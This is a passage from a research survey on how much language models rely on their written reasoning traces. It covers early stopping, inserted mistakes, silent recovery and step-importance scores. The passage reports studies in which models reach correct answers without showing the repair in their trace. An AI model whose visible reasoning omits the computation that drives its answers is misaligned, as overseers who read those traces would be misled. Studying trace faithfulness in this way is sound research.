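Stopping a trace once the answer has settled should do little harm, but a rule that runs while the model is writing cannot tell whether an answer will last. Liu and Wang tried ending the trace once the model, forced to answer after each sentence, gave the same answer several times in a row. For their 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 35% to 38% on NaturalQuestions, but fell from 91% to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73% to 13% on AIME 2024. They could identify the lasting answer only by looking back over the finished trace.

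Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, examined why such rules fail. They made models answer at regular intervals, every 64 tokens in their densest test, without changing the trace. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Of this model's 1,500 traces on MATH-500, 736 repeated an answer three times and later abandoned it, and 84% of those ended with the correct answer.

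They argue that many early answers are placeholders, which the model gives only because the suffix forces it to answer. To test this, they added two different suffixes to the same unfinished text. In the first tenth of a trace, the two suffixes produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. Overall, the two were about equally accurate. If the model had already settled on an answer, the wording of the suffix should have made little difference. This is a serious problem for any study that treats an early forced answer as the answer the model had reached by that point.

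Requiring more matching answers before stopping helps only up to a point. A rule that waited for 12 matching answers cut token use by 32%, but in 216 cases it stopped the model at an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of these cases, the model would have corrected a mistake, and in only 16 would it have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In the other 45, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

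Confidence seems to be a better signal than repetition for when to stop reasoning. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) stop the trace only when the model reaches a point where it might change its line of reasoning and is highly confident in a trial answer. They report traces 19–80% shorter, on average, with slightly higher accuracy. When Mo and colleagues tested this method on their own traces, it reduced tokens by 28% and accuracy by 0.3 points.

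Even so, a model can be highly confident before it has finished reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied both kinds of rule after every step, across five models and five benchmarks. The first answer to pass the confidence rule was wrong 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the rule requiring three repetitions. These figures overstate how many errors early stopping causes, because they include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, but confidence still did better than repetition, as Mo and colleagues found. This also gives some support to Scalena and colleagues' boundary, which combines confidence with agreement with the final answer. But Scalena and colleagues used only one wording of the suffix for maths and multiple-choice questions, so a different wording might still move the boundary.

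*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher result from limiting how many tokens a model could write. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with half of its usual number of tokens, against 53% when told to answer without explicit reasoning. The paper suggests that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models, but it describes no step that closed the thinking block and forced an answer. A model that ran out of tokens mid-thought may have given no answer, which would count as wrong. The result shows how much a strict limit can reduce accuracy in practice, but it is weak evidence about what the model would have answered from the unfinished text.

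Scalena and colleagues' mid-guesses also show that reasoning before the boundary can change the answer. Among gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, those with a mid-guess were more than twice as long as those without. Different traces for the same problem often had the same mid-guesses, with a typical overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guesses were probably not random. Some may have been intermediate results that the model put in the box because it had no better answer yet, and these would also recur across traces. Either way, the answer at that point was wrong and later reasoning replaced it.

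### Whether the late steps are useful checks

Much of the text after the boundary looks like checking. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the answer could still change.

Researchers locate the boundary after the fact, so it cannot show whether these checks are useful. Suppose a model confidently reaches a wrong answer, checks it, finds the mistake and corrects it. The wrong answer then counts as a mid-guess, and the check will usually fall before the boundary. The checks after the boundary are only those that did not overturn the answer, and in Scalena and colleagues' selected traces that answer was nearly always correct. A check that confirms a correct answer has worked properly, even though deleting it changes nothing.

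Studies that count corrections directly find few. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models wrote after the first candidate answer in their traces. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also counted checks of intermediate results and found that 85–95% only confirmed earlier reasoning.

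We would expect few corrections if the model's first answer is usually right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first answer is right in 95 of 100 traces and checking corrects two of the five mistakes. Checking then fixes 40% of the errors, but only 2% of traces contain a correction. The published figures also count reflections, and a trace may contain many reflections even though only one needs to find the mistake.

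How often the model recovers from a wrong answer is the more useful figure. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) forced an answer after the first step and found that when that answer was wrong, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that full reasoning often reproduced a wrong answer the model had given without reasoning. Both results suggest that later steps are poor at correcting early errors. But models tend to get hard questions wrong at every stage, so the early error may not have caused the later one. In Mo and colleagues' traces, the model replaced most abandoned answers with correct ones, but those traces came from problems it could usually solve.

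There is better evidence that models do not check more when they need to. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, models wrote about as much after a first step that was already sufficient as after a wrong one. *First Try Matters* found more reflection on easier problems. Some checking seems to happen whether or not it is needed. It could still catch some errors, but it wastes tokens on answers that are already right.

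Zhai and colleagues attribute the habit to training. They assume that a problem needs K successful steps and that each attempt succeeds with some fixed probability. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that stops after a finite average time always has some chance of stopping too soon, and it could reduce that chance by continuing. No such model is therefore optimal unless the reward also penalizes length. This explains why traces are long, but it does not show that the extra text is useless, since in their argument the additional attempts raise the chance of success. The argument also does not account for the possibility that more reasoning could spoil a correct answer.

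An experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, cited by Mo and colleagues, suggests that more reasoning can help. The researchers made a model continue when it would have closed its thinking block, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%. Scalena and colleagues also warn against concluding that late steps have no function. These steps might, for example, adjust the model's confidence or help it with a follow-up question, and a forced answer would not show either effect.

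A direct test would start from the first answer the model writes in its own trace, rather than one forced by a suffix. Researchers would cut the trace there, let the model continue in a second run, and compare the first answer with the final one, separating cases where the first was right from those where it was wrong. If the checks are useful, they should correct a good share of the wrong answers and spoil few of the right ones. Natural mistakes are scarce on easy questions, and on hard ones the model may not find the correct answer however long it checks. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a mistake in a solution that the model can otherwise complete.

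## Inserting mistakes and watching what the model does next

Inserting a mistake into a trace shows whether the model uses a step that is present, whereas cutting the trace shows whether the model could have answered without the missing text. Researchers insert mistakes in two ways. In a continuation test, they alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest of the trace. In a finished-trace test, they alter a complete trace and have the model answer from it immediately.

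A continuation test can detect whether later steps build on earlier ones, and researchers can read how the model handles the mistake. But the model can also correct the mistake, which makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret. A finished-trace test gives the model much less opportunity to do that, but the rest of the trace still contains the original reasoning, and usually the original answer, so the result depends heavily on which words the researchers change. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited complete traces from four Qwen3 models answering questions about a set of paragraphs. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40–58% of correct answers wrong, compared with 5–11% for deleting a step. *The Last Word Often Wins* likewise found that models mostly follow an answer stated at the end of a trace, even when the earlier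 steps contradict it.

One way round this is to edit the trace so that it argues for the opposite answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* did this with five small instruction-tuned models. On a task that asked whether a statement contained an anachronism, the edited traces flipped more than half of each model's answers, while replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis flipped no more than a fifth. The models could do the task without a trace, but they often followed a misleading one. A changed answer therefore shows that the text can influence the model, but not that the model's own reasoning produced its original answer.

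### The adding-mistakes test

In a continuation test, Lanham and colleagues gave a base model, which had no fine-tuning on human feedback, the question and one sentence of the trace, and asked it to rewrite the sentence with at least one mistake. The prompt included three examples, one of which changed a statement that pro bono work is voluntary and unpaid to say that the law requires it. The main model then continued the trace from the altered sentence and answered when given the usual separate prompt.

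In the television example, where the base model changed 24% to 20%, the main model got 6%, and the mistake changed its answer from D, 7.2%, to C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues note that the model often picks the closest option when its result is not listed, and they give this case as an example. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have answered D, and the test would have counted the mistake as having no effect even though the model had followed it exactly.

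The researchers calculated an AOC for each task, as they did for early answering.

| Task | Adding-mistakes AOC | Early-answering AOC |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The two tests rank the tasks almost identically, which is some evidence that both measure how much the model depends on its written reasoning. Roughly half of the answers changed on AQuA, averaged over the position of the mistake, but very few did on ARC Easy.

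The scores for adding mistakes are higher than those for early answering on every task. Part of the difference may be chance, because the main model writes new text after a mistake but not in early answering. That text is partly random, so the model would sometimes reach a different answer even if it continued from the original sentence. Letting it continue from unaltered sentences as well would show how much of the score comes from chance. The base model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have given the main model no plausible mistake to follow, which would lower the scores.

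Here too, Lanham and colleagues take an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The model may have ignored the altered sentence, but it may also have corrected the mistake. Suppose it had continued the television trace by pointing out that the figure in the question is 24%, and had then calculated 7.2%. The answer would still be D, and the trace would be a good account of how the model reached it. Correcting the mistake and ignoring it affect the AOC in the same way, so researchers have to read what the model writes after the mistake to tell them apart.

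### Recovering with and without saying so

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, inserted errors by hand, using Gao's method of changing one number in a correct trace and letting the model continue. They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B on four sets of maths word problems, including GSM8K. They kept only the cases in which carrying the error through would have led to a wrong answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had recovered.

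On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of the errors, Claude 3 Opus from 70% and Llama 3 from 42%. The annotators classed a recovery as faithful if the text showed how the model got back to the correct value. GPT-4 recovered faithfully in 52% of all cases, Claude 3 Opus in 3% and Llama 3 in 1%. In the other recoveries, the model usually continued as if the wrong number were not there and still reached the correct answer.

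In the paper's main text, a response is "faithful" only if the model explicitly identifies the error, but the annotation rules also accept a model that redoes the calculation or writes the correct value without comment. GPT-4's 52% is therefore an upper limit on how often it acknowledged an error. The other two models' low figures are more striking because even an uncommented recalculation would have counted.

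The researchers then varied the size and location of the error. Adding 101 to a number instead of 1 raised GPT-4's recovery rate on GSM8K from 79% to 98%. Its visible repairs rose from 51% to 81% of cases, while its silent recoveries fell from 28% to 17%. Llama 3's recovery rate rose from 32% to 79%, but most of the additional recoveries were silent. Only GPT-4 was tested on the location of the error. It recovered in 95–99% of cases when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier, for example in the question, because it could copy the correct figure. When the number was a new result that it had to recalculate, it recovered in 74–79% of cases. The rate fell to 26–54% when the wrong result appeared twice, since repeating an error makes it look like an established result.

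Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and silent recoveries come from distinct mechanisms, because changes to the error affected them differently. The results would also fit a model that repairs errors through one mechanism and has a separate tendency to mention them or not. Results from Claude 3 Opus give some support to this second explanation. When the prompt told the model to notice and fix any mistakes, its visible recoveries rose from 2–4% of cases to 12–17%, while its silent recoveries changed much less. A simple instruction can therefore affect how often a model shows a repair, so a silent recovery is weak evidence that the model can't report one.

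Inserted errors may also differ from the ones models make themselves. Yee and colleagues examined 74 of GPT-4's own faulty traces and found only 7 with a calculation error that the model then carried forward. They take this as preliminary evidence that their inserted errors are realistic, but it also suggests that most natural errors are different.

### Damage to the traces of reasoning models

Reasoning models have much more opportunity to recover from an inserted mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They interrupted each model's own trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, changed the text at that point, deleted the rest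 and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as majority-robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations gave the correct answer.

There were seven interventions. Six of them affected only the latest step:

- adding a correct step by a model that is not a reasoning model
- inserting random characters until they made up a third of the step
- replacing the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
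- adding a wrong reasoning step
- inserting a made-up mathematical fact
- replacing the step with the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic

The seventh reworded the whole trace up to that point, and was the only one that generally lowered robustness.

Researchers inserted text into the reasoning trace of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model was looking for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes a three-digit number 12 less than nine times the original. When they inserted a false rule that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front, the model replied that this was "not quite right", restated the condition from the problem and carried on. When they inserted a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War, it remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it.

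The models usually recovered, with majority robustness close to 100% in most conditions. The smallest model did worst, larger models generally did better, and damage early in the reasoning did more harm than damage later on. The strongest models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, still answered correctly more than 99% of the time after up to five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) used a harsher set-up, in which the model has to continue from an unhelpful thought placed at the start of its thinking block. Von Recum and colleagues consider this closer to an attack through the prompt, since the model has no reasoning of its own to return to. That may also partly explain why early damage was worse in their own tests.

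Some of the robustness comes from using only problems that every model could solve from the question alone, so a model whose reasoning went wrong could start again. When the researchers had one model continue another's damaged trace, the result depended almost entirely on which model continued it. QwQ-32B was majority-robust on 97% of traces that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun. The small model was majority-robust on only 67% of traces that QwQ-32B had begun, barely above its 65% on its own traces.

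Some of the inserted mistakes may not have been mistakes either. The paper's example of a wrong step for the two-digit problem is that the new number is 500 more than the original and 12 less than nine times the original, but both of these are true. If this happened often, the results for wrong steps overstate how well models recover from mistakes.

### Doubt and the cost of recovery

The models often expressed doubt just after the damage, with words such as "wait". A language model classified the first 20 sentences of each continuation. In undamaged traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after irrelevant or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in continuations that reached the correct answer.

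That difference alone doesn't show that doubt helps, so von Recum and colleagues also added the word "Wait" straight after the damage on the logic problems. The table shows the average gain in majority robustness across models when the damage came at the 10% point, and the median change in trace length among the nine models, excluding the inserted text.

| Intervention | Gain from adding "Wait" (points) | Median change in trace length (%) |
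|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 0.6 | +6 |
| Random characters | 2.2 | +18 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | +158 |
| Wrong reasoning step | 0.9 | +16 |
| Made-up fact | 1.1 | +20 |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | 20.5 | +35 |

Adding "Wait" helped a lot when the model might otherwise have stayed on the wrong topic. It helped very little with wrong steps and made-up facts, though models that already recover nearly every time have little room to improve. The experiment supports the idea that doubt brings a model back to its problem, but it is weaker evidence that doubt helps the model find a mistake.

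Recovery can also take much more text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace by 229% on average, but two models account for much of this increase. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 665% more and Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 625% more, while the other seven averaged about 110%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote about 400% more after a correct step by another model, so its extra length was not mainly a response to errors. For most models, wrong steps and false facts added only 9–32% to the trace. These models seem to have dealt with actual mistakes quickly and written far more in response to irrelevant text.

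These results provide little evidence about faithfulness, and von Recum and colleagues present them as a study of robustness. A model that corrects an inserted mistake may depend heavily on the reasoning it writes afterwards. Researchers cannot tell from the final answer whether it does, because the trace contains both the damaged step and the new reasoning.

### Inserted steps that change the answer options

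Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, used a score that distinguishes ignoring an inserted mistake from correcting it. They gave six open reasoning models the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU. At the start, middle or end of a trace, they inserted a step that misstated the answer options. The step either moved every option to a different letter or changed the option the model had originally chosen so that it was no longer correct.

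Suppose the model originally chose B, 19%, and the inserted step lists 19% as option C. The model responds faithfully if it explicitly rejects the new list and keeps B, or if it accepts the list and answers C. It responds unfaithfully if it answers B without mentioning the discrepancy, or if it rejects the new list but changes its answer anyway. A language model judged whether each continuation corrected the inserted step and extracted the continuation's conclusion.

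Average rates of faithful responses ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA and from 49% to 68% on MMLU. Larger models generally scored higher. Skywork-OR1, which was built by applying further reinforcement learning to the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored about the same as that model. Continuations that explicitly corrected the step were more often faithful than those that did not.

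Xiong and colleagues also found higher rates when the inserted step looked like backtracking than when it looked like ordinary reasoning. For QwQ-32B on GPQA, the rate with moved options was 69% for backtracking steps and 40% for ordinary ones. They suggest that backtracking makes the model re-examine its reasoning. However, the ordinary step only described the model checking the options again, while the backtracking step included the claim that "a reliable external correction has just come in". The models may have responded to that claim of authority or to a more noticeable interruption. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models depend more on the backtracking they write themselves.

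The scoring rule is clearly better than counting every unchanged answer as a failure, but it has limits. The correct options are still in the question, so a model can reasonably go back to them without mentioning the false copy. An answer can also change because the model was already unsure. In one of the paper's examples, QwQ-32B rejected a false list but still switched from its original choice. Inserting a correct list of options would show how often an interruption alone changes the answer.

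### Changing the conclusion of a finished trace

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed only the conclusion of a finished trace. They either added a bare statement that another option was correct or had GPT-4o-mini write a plausible argument for it. After the thinking block, the model either had to answer immediately or could write an explanation first.

Draft-answer consistency measures how often the answer matched the new conclusion. Average rates ranged from 20% to 46% on GPQA and from 13% to 82% on MMLU. Models were usually more consistent when they answered immediately. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model followed a bare conclusion 40% of the time when answering immediately and 17% when it could explain first. The text after the thinking block thus does more than summarize, so someone who reads only the thinking block may miss reasoning that changes the answer.

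A model with low consistency may still have used its trace. If hundreds of sentences support one option and the last two assert another without giving a reason, a model that keeps the first option may have followed most of the trace. QwQ-32B had the lowest consistency on both question sets, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to stronger preferences after reinforcement learning. This test does not show whether those preferences come from the question or from the unaltered part of the trace.

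The other measure, draft reliance, is how often the model gave the same answer with and without an explanation. Xiong and colleagues take a match to mean that the trace alone determined the answer. But QwQ-32B scored 86% for reliance on MMLU and only 13% for consistency, so its answer usually stayed the same but was seldom the one in the altered conclusion. A model that answered directly from the question would produce the same pattern, so high draft reliance on its own is not evidence that the model used the trace.

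### Ignoring a mistake or repairing it

Researchers in all these studies have to decide what an unchanged answer means. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to measure how often each possibility occurs. They inserted an error into correct traces by Google's Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and let the model continue. A language model sorted more than 21,000 continuations into three groups. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28% of them and explicitly corrected it in 27%. In the remaining 45%, it reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, which the paper calls silent bypass.

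The split between correction and bypass depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu used four versions of the prompt to have the judge reclassify the continuations that had not carried the error through, and the share classed as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators using the same definitions agreed with each other on 97% of a sample of 500, so people can apparently make the distinction consistently when it is clearly defined. The annotators also classed many of the judge's corrections as bypasses, so the 27% is probably too high.

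The share of continuations that carried the error through is more dependable, because annotators agreed with 96% of the paper's labels on whether this had happened. The share also stayed the same across the four prompts, but this is weaker evidence because it happened only because the judge did not reclassify those cases. The annotators disagreed more on BIG-Bench Hard, where they reclassified 40% of a small sample of supposed carried errors as silent bypasses, mostly because the automatic scoring had marked correct answers wrong. Errors carried through more often when they came early, in 34% of cases a quarter of the way through the trace and 23% at three-quarters, which agrees with what von Recum and colleagues found in reasoning models.

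The table shows how each study scores a continuation that ends with the original, correct answer.

| Study | The model openly corrects the mistake | The model does not mention the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Sign of post-hoc reasoning | Sign of post-hoc reasoning |
| Yee and colleagues | Faithful | Faithful if it recalculates or writes the correct value, otherwise unfaithful |
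| Von Recum and colleagues | Robust | Robust |
| Xiong and colleagues (inserted steps) | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Jia and Mu | Self-correction | Silent bypass |

These choices can give the same model very different scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows the mistake in 20 of 100 continuations, openly corrects it in 50 and never mentions it in 30. The answer depended on the trace in 20% of cases by Lanham and colleagues' measure. The model was faithful in 70% by Xiong and colleagues' rule, and robust in 80% by a simple count of correct answers. A reasoning model that checks its work will therefore tend to score badly on the original adding-mistakes test, even if its answer depends on what it writes while checking.

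The continuation shows whether the model took the inserted mistake into account only when the model comments on it. If the model says nothing, it may have ignored the mistake, or it may have used the sentence, detected the error internally and compensated for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls the second case silent error correction and counts it as a failure of faithfulness, because the answer came from computation that the trace does not show. This is a fair description of the altered trace, but the researchers wrote the mistake, and a model that silently compensates for someone else's error may still describe its own reasoning accurately when nobody interferes.

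Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for this kind of compensation. GPT-5 wrote an arithmetic error for each question, and the researchers placed it at the start of the thinking block. In one case, the error 3 + 4 = 6 led the model to end its thinking with $20, but it then gave the correct answer, $18. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in this way on 55–78% of GSM8K questions and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error on 43% of questions and recovered silently on 20%.

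The models might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again after the thinking block. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question and, in a separate check, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recoveries still occurred, which is good evidence that the models were using something in the trace. But they may not have detected the error, because a trace usually repeats the numbers from the question, and a model could redo the calculation from those without comparing its result with the wrong one.

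Silent recovery was much rarer with natural mistakes. On unaltered GSM8K questions, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model ended its thinking with a wrong result 17.5% of the time, and gave the correct answer in only about a ninth of those cases. Natural mistakes mostly occur on problems that are hard for the model, whereas researchers usually insert mistakes into problems it can solve. High recovery rates from inserted mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recover from its own.

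A model might also respond unusually because it detects an edit to its trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, could detect such edits. They altered half of the traces and warned the models of possible changes. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had changed, even when half the text was missing, and without the warning they did no better than chance. The models were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own.

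Suspicion of tampering therefore probably explains few of the recoveries in the other studies, at least for open models like these. But Napa and colleagues deleted and reworded text, added irrelevant steps and substituted traces. They did not insert deliberate mistakes, and a model can notice that a sum is wrong without suspecting that somebody else wrote it.

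## Measuring the effect of single steps

A result for a whole trace can hide large differences between its steps. If a model keeps its answer after researchers damage most parts of a trace, its average dependence on the trace looks low, even if one sentence decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem, where a reasoning model made two remarks that read much alike. It wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer. The second led it to a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

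Researchers test whether a single step is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A step is necessary if removing or damaging it harms the answer while the other steps stay intact. It is sufficient if the model can still reach the answer from it when the other steps are damaged. In the television trace, the last sentence, which names choice D, is probably sufficient. It may not be necessary, because a model that has just read "7.2%" can pick D without it. If a trace states the same result twice, both statements may be sufficient without either being necessary.

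### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) combine the two properties in a True-Thinking Score (TTS). For each sentence, they force an answer immediately after it and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached after the full trace. They do this four times: with everything intact, with only the sentence altered, with only the earlier sentences altered, and with both altered. To alter a sentence, they shift its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction.

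Let P(c, x) be the confidence, where c is 1 if the earlier sentences are intact and 0 if they are altered, and x does the same for the sentence being tested. Then

necessity effect = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)

sufficiency effect = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)

TTS = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

The following confidences are invented.

| | Sentence intact | Sentence altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
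| Earlier sentences intact | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Earlier sentences altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is ½ (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.30. A test of necessity alone would have missed most of the effect, because the intact earlier sentences were nearly enough for the model to reach its answer. The score uses absolute values, so a sentence counts equally whether it raises or lowers the model's confidence, because the score is meant to measure whether the model used the sentence at all.

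Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it looks useful but has almost no effect. On MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH-500 samples, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, though Kimi-K2.6 had a higher share than the smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps scored far higher than the rest. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the mean score on AIME problems was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

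To check the ranking, the researchers removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly as they removed high-scoring ones. The score therefore identifies text that the model needs in a finished trace. But sentences that state the answer are likely to score high, so part of this effect may come from the model copying the answer.

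Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, although the paper gives it as 66%. The model could at least learn to reach the same accuracy without much of this text.

### Limits of the score

The threshold of 0.005 is arbitrary because the score is continuous. Zhao and colleagues have some indirect evidence for a higher threshold. When they used the scores to build a direction for steering the model's activations, steps scoring below 0.03 were hardly distinguishable from those scoring zero. By that standard, 0.005 is cautious, and a higher threshold would count more steps as decorative.

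The timing of the forced answer probably pushes the share the other way, because the model has to answer straight after the sentence being tested. An early calculation may be essential to the solution but too far from the answer to change the model's confidence. All four confidences are then close to zero, and so is the score. This would explain why later steps score higher on average, and perhaps why most of the low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations. Some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative may have contributed to the answer later in the trace.

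Altering only numbers causes a different problem. If a sentence contains no numbers, the researchers delete it instead, so its score measures the effect of deletion rather than alteration. Earlier sentences without numbers stay unchanged, even in the condition meant to alter the earlier text. In one of the paper's examples, a Nemotron model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth, so the paper presents the check as decorative. But the text before the check already ends in "cot x", which has no number to change. The answer was therefore present in all four conditions, and the check had no missing answer to restore.

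Numbers are rare in common-sense questions, so GPT-5 wrote the altered sentences. In one, it replaced bookstores with train stations as the places designed to sell books and periodicals. Most steps again scored low and a few scored high, so the uneven pattern does not come only from editing numbers.

### Deleting steps until the answer fails

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests necessity by removing one step and sufficiency by showing the model one step alone. It combines them into a score for the whole trace:

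score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Here, necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. In the paper's example, two of six steps are necessary and one is sufficient, so the score is 0.33 × (1 − 0.17), or about 0.28. Sufficiency lowers this score but raises the True-Thinking Score, because Zhao and colleagues want to know whether the model used a particular step, while this score is meant to show whether the answer depends on several steps together. A trace that ends by stating its answer gets a lower score, even if the model needed every earlier step to find that answer.

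Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted multiple steps from each trace, looking for the smallest group that still gave the correct answer. They first removed every step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it alone, which avoids one weakness of the single-step deletions by Zhai and colleagues. They also excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, and cut each trace at the first point where the model could answer correctly. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion only if at least four of five sampled answers were still correct and the model might plausibly have written the shortened text.

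The researchers ranked the steps by how strongly each one affected the probabilities of later text, then used that ranking to order the deletions. On average, 18–31% of the steps remained across five reasoning models and two sets of maths problems. Trying the deletions in random order left almost as few, 22–33%, and did better than the ranking for one model on one set. Several different small groups of steps may therefore be enough for the same answer. If so, a step's absence from one such group does not show that the model ignored it.

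### Resampling from a sentence

All of these methods give the model text that it did not write, or text with a gap in it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having the model write new continuations itself. For each sentence in a trace, they sample 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. Each continuation runs to a final answer, so they can compare how often each answer occurs with and without the sentence.

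They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over all answers a, where p is the distribution from before the sentence and q is the distribution from after it. Suppose 40 of the first 100 continuations end in the answer 19 and 60 in the answer 20, while 90 of the second 100 end in 19 and 10 in 20. The divergence is then 0.4 ln (0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln (0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

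When a model restarts from just before a sentence, it often writes nearly the same sentence again, which gives little evidence of what would happen without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning, which they judge by comparing a separate language model's numerical representations of the two sentences. They call the resulting divergence counterfactual importance.

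They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences, and used a language model to label each sentence's function. Planning and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, mattered more than computation or recalling facts. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model showed the same pattern. However, twenty traces per model is a small sample, and a change of plan can more easily alter the result on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

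The researchers also forced the model to answer after each sentence, and by this measure computation produced the largest changes. This ranking and the one from resampling can both be right. A calculation gives the model a number it can use immediately, so the forced answer changes. But once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same calculation in every continuation, so resampling the calculation changes little. Resampling a new plan changes more, but the plan has little effect on a forced answer because it helps only if the model has room to carry it out.

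One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four to get 20, overlooking a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rises sharply in continuations sampled after that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point gives zero accuracy, so the early-answering test would have missed the effect of sentence 13.

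### Steps that were predictable anyway

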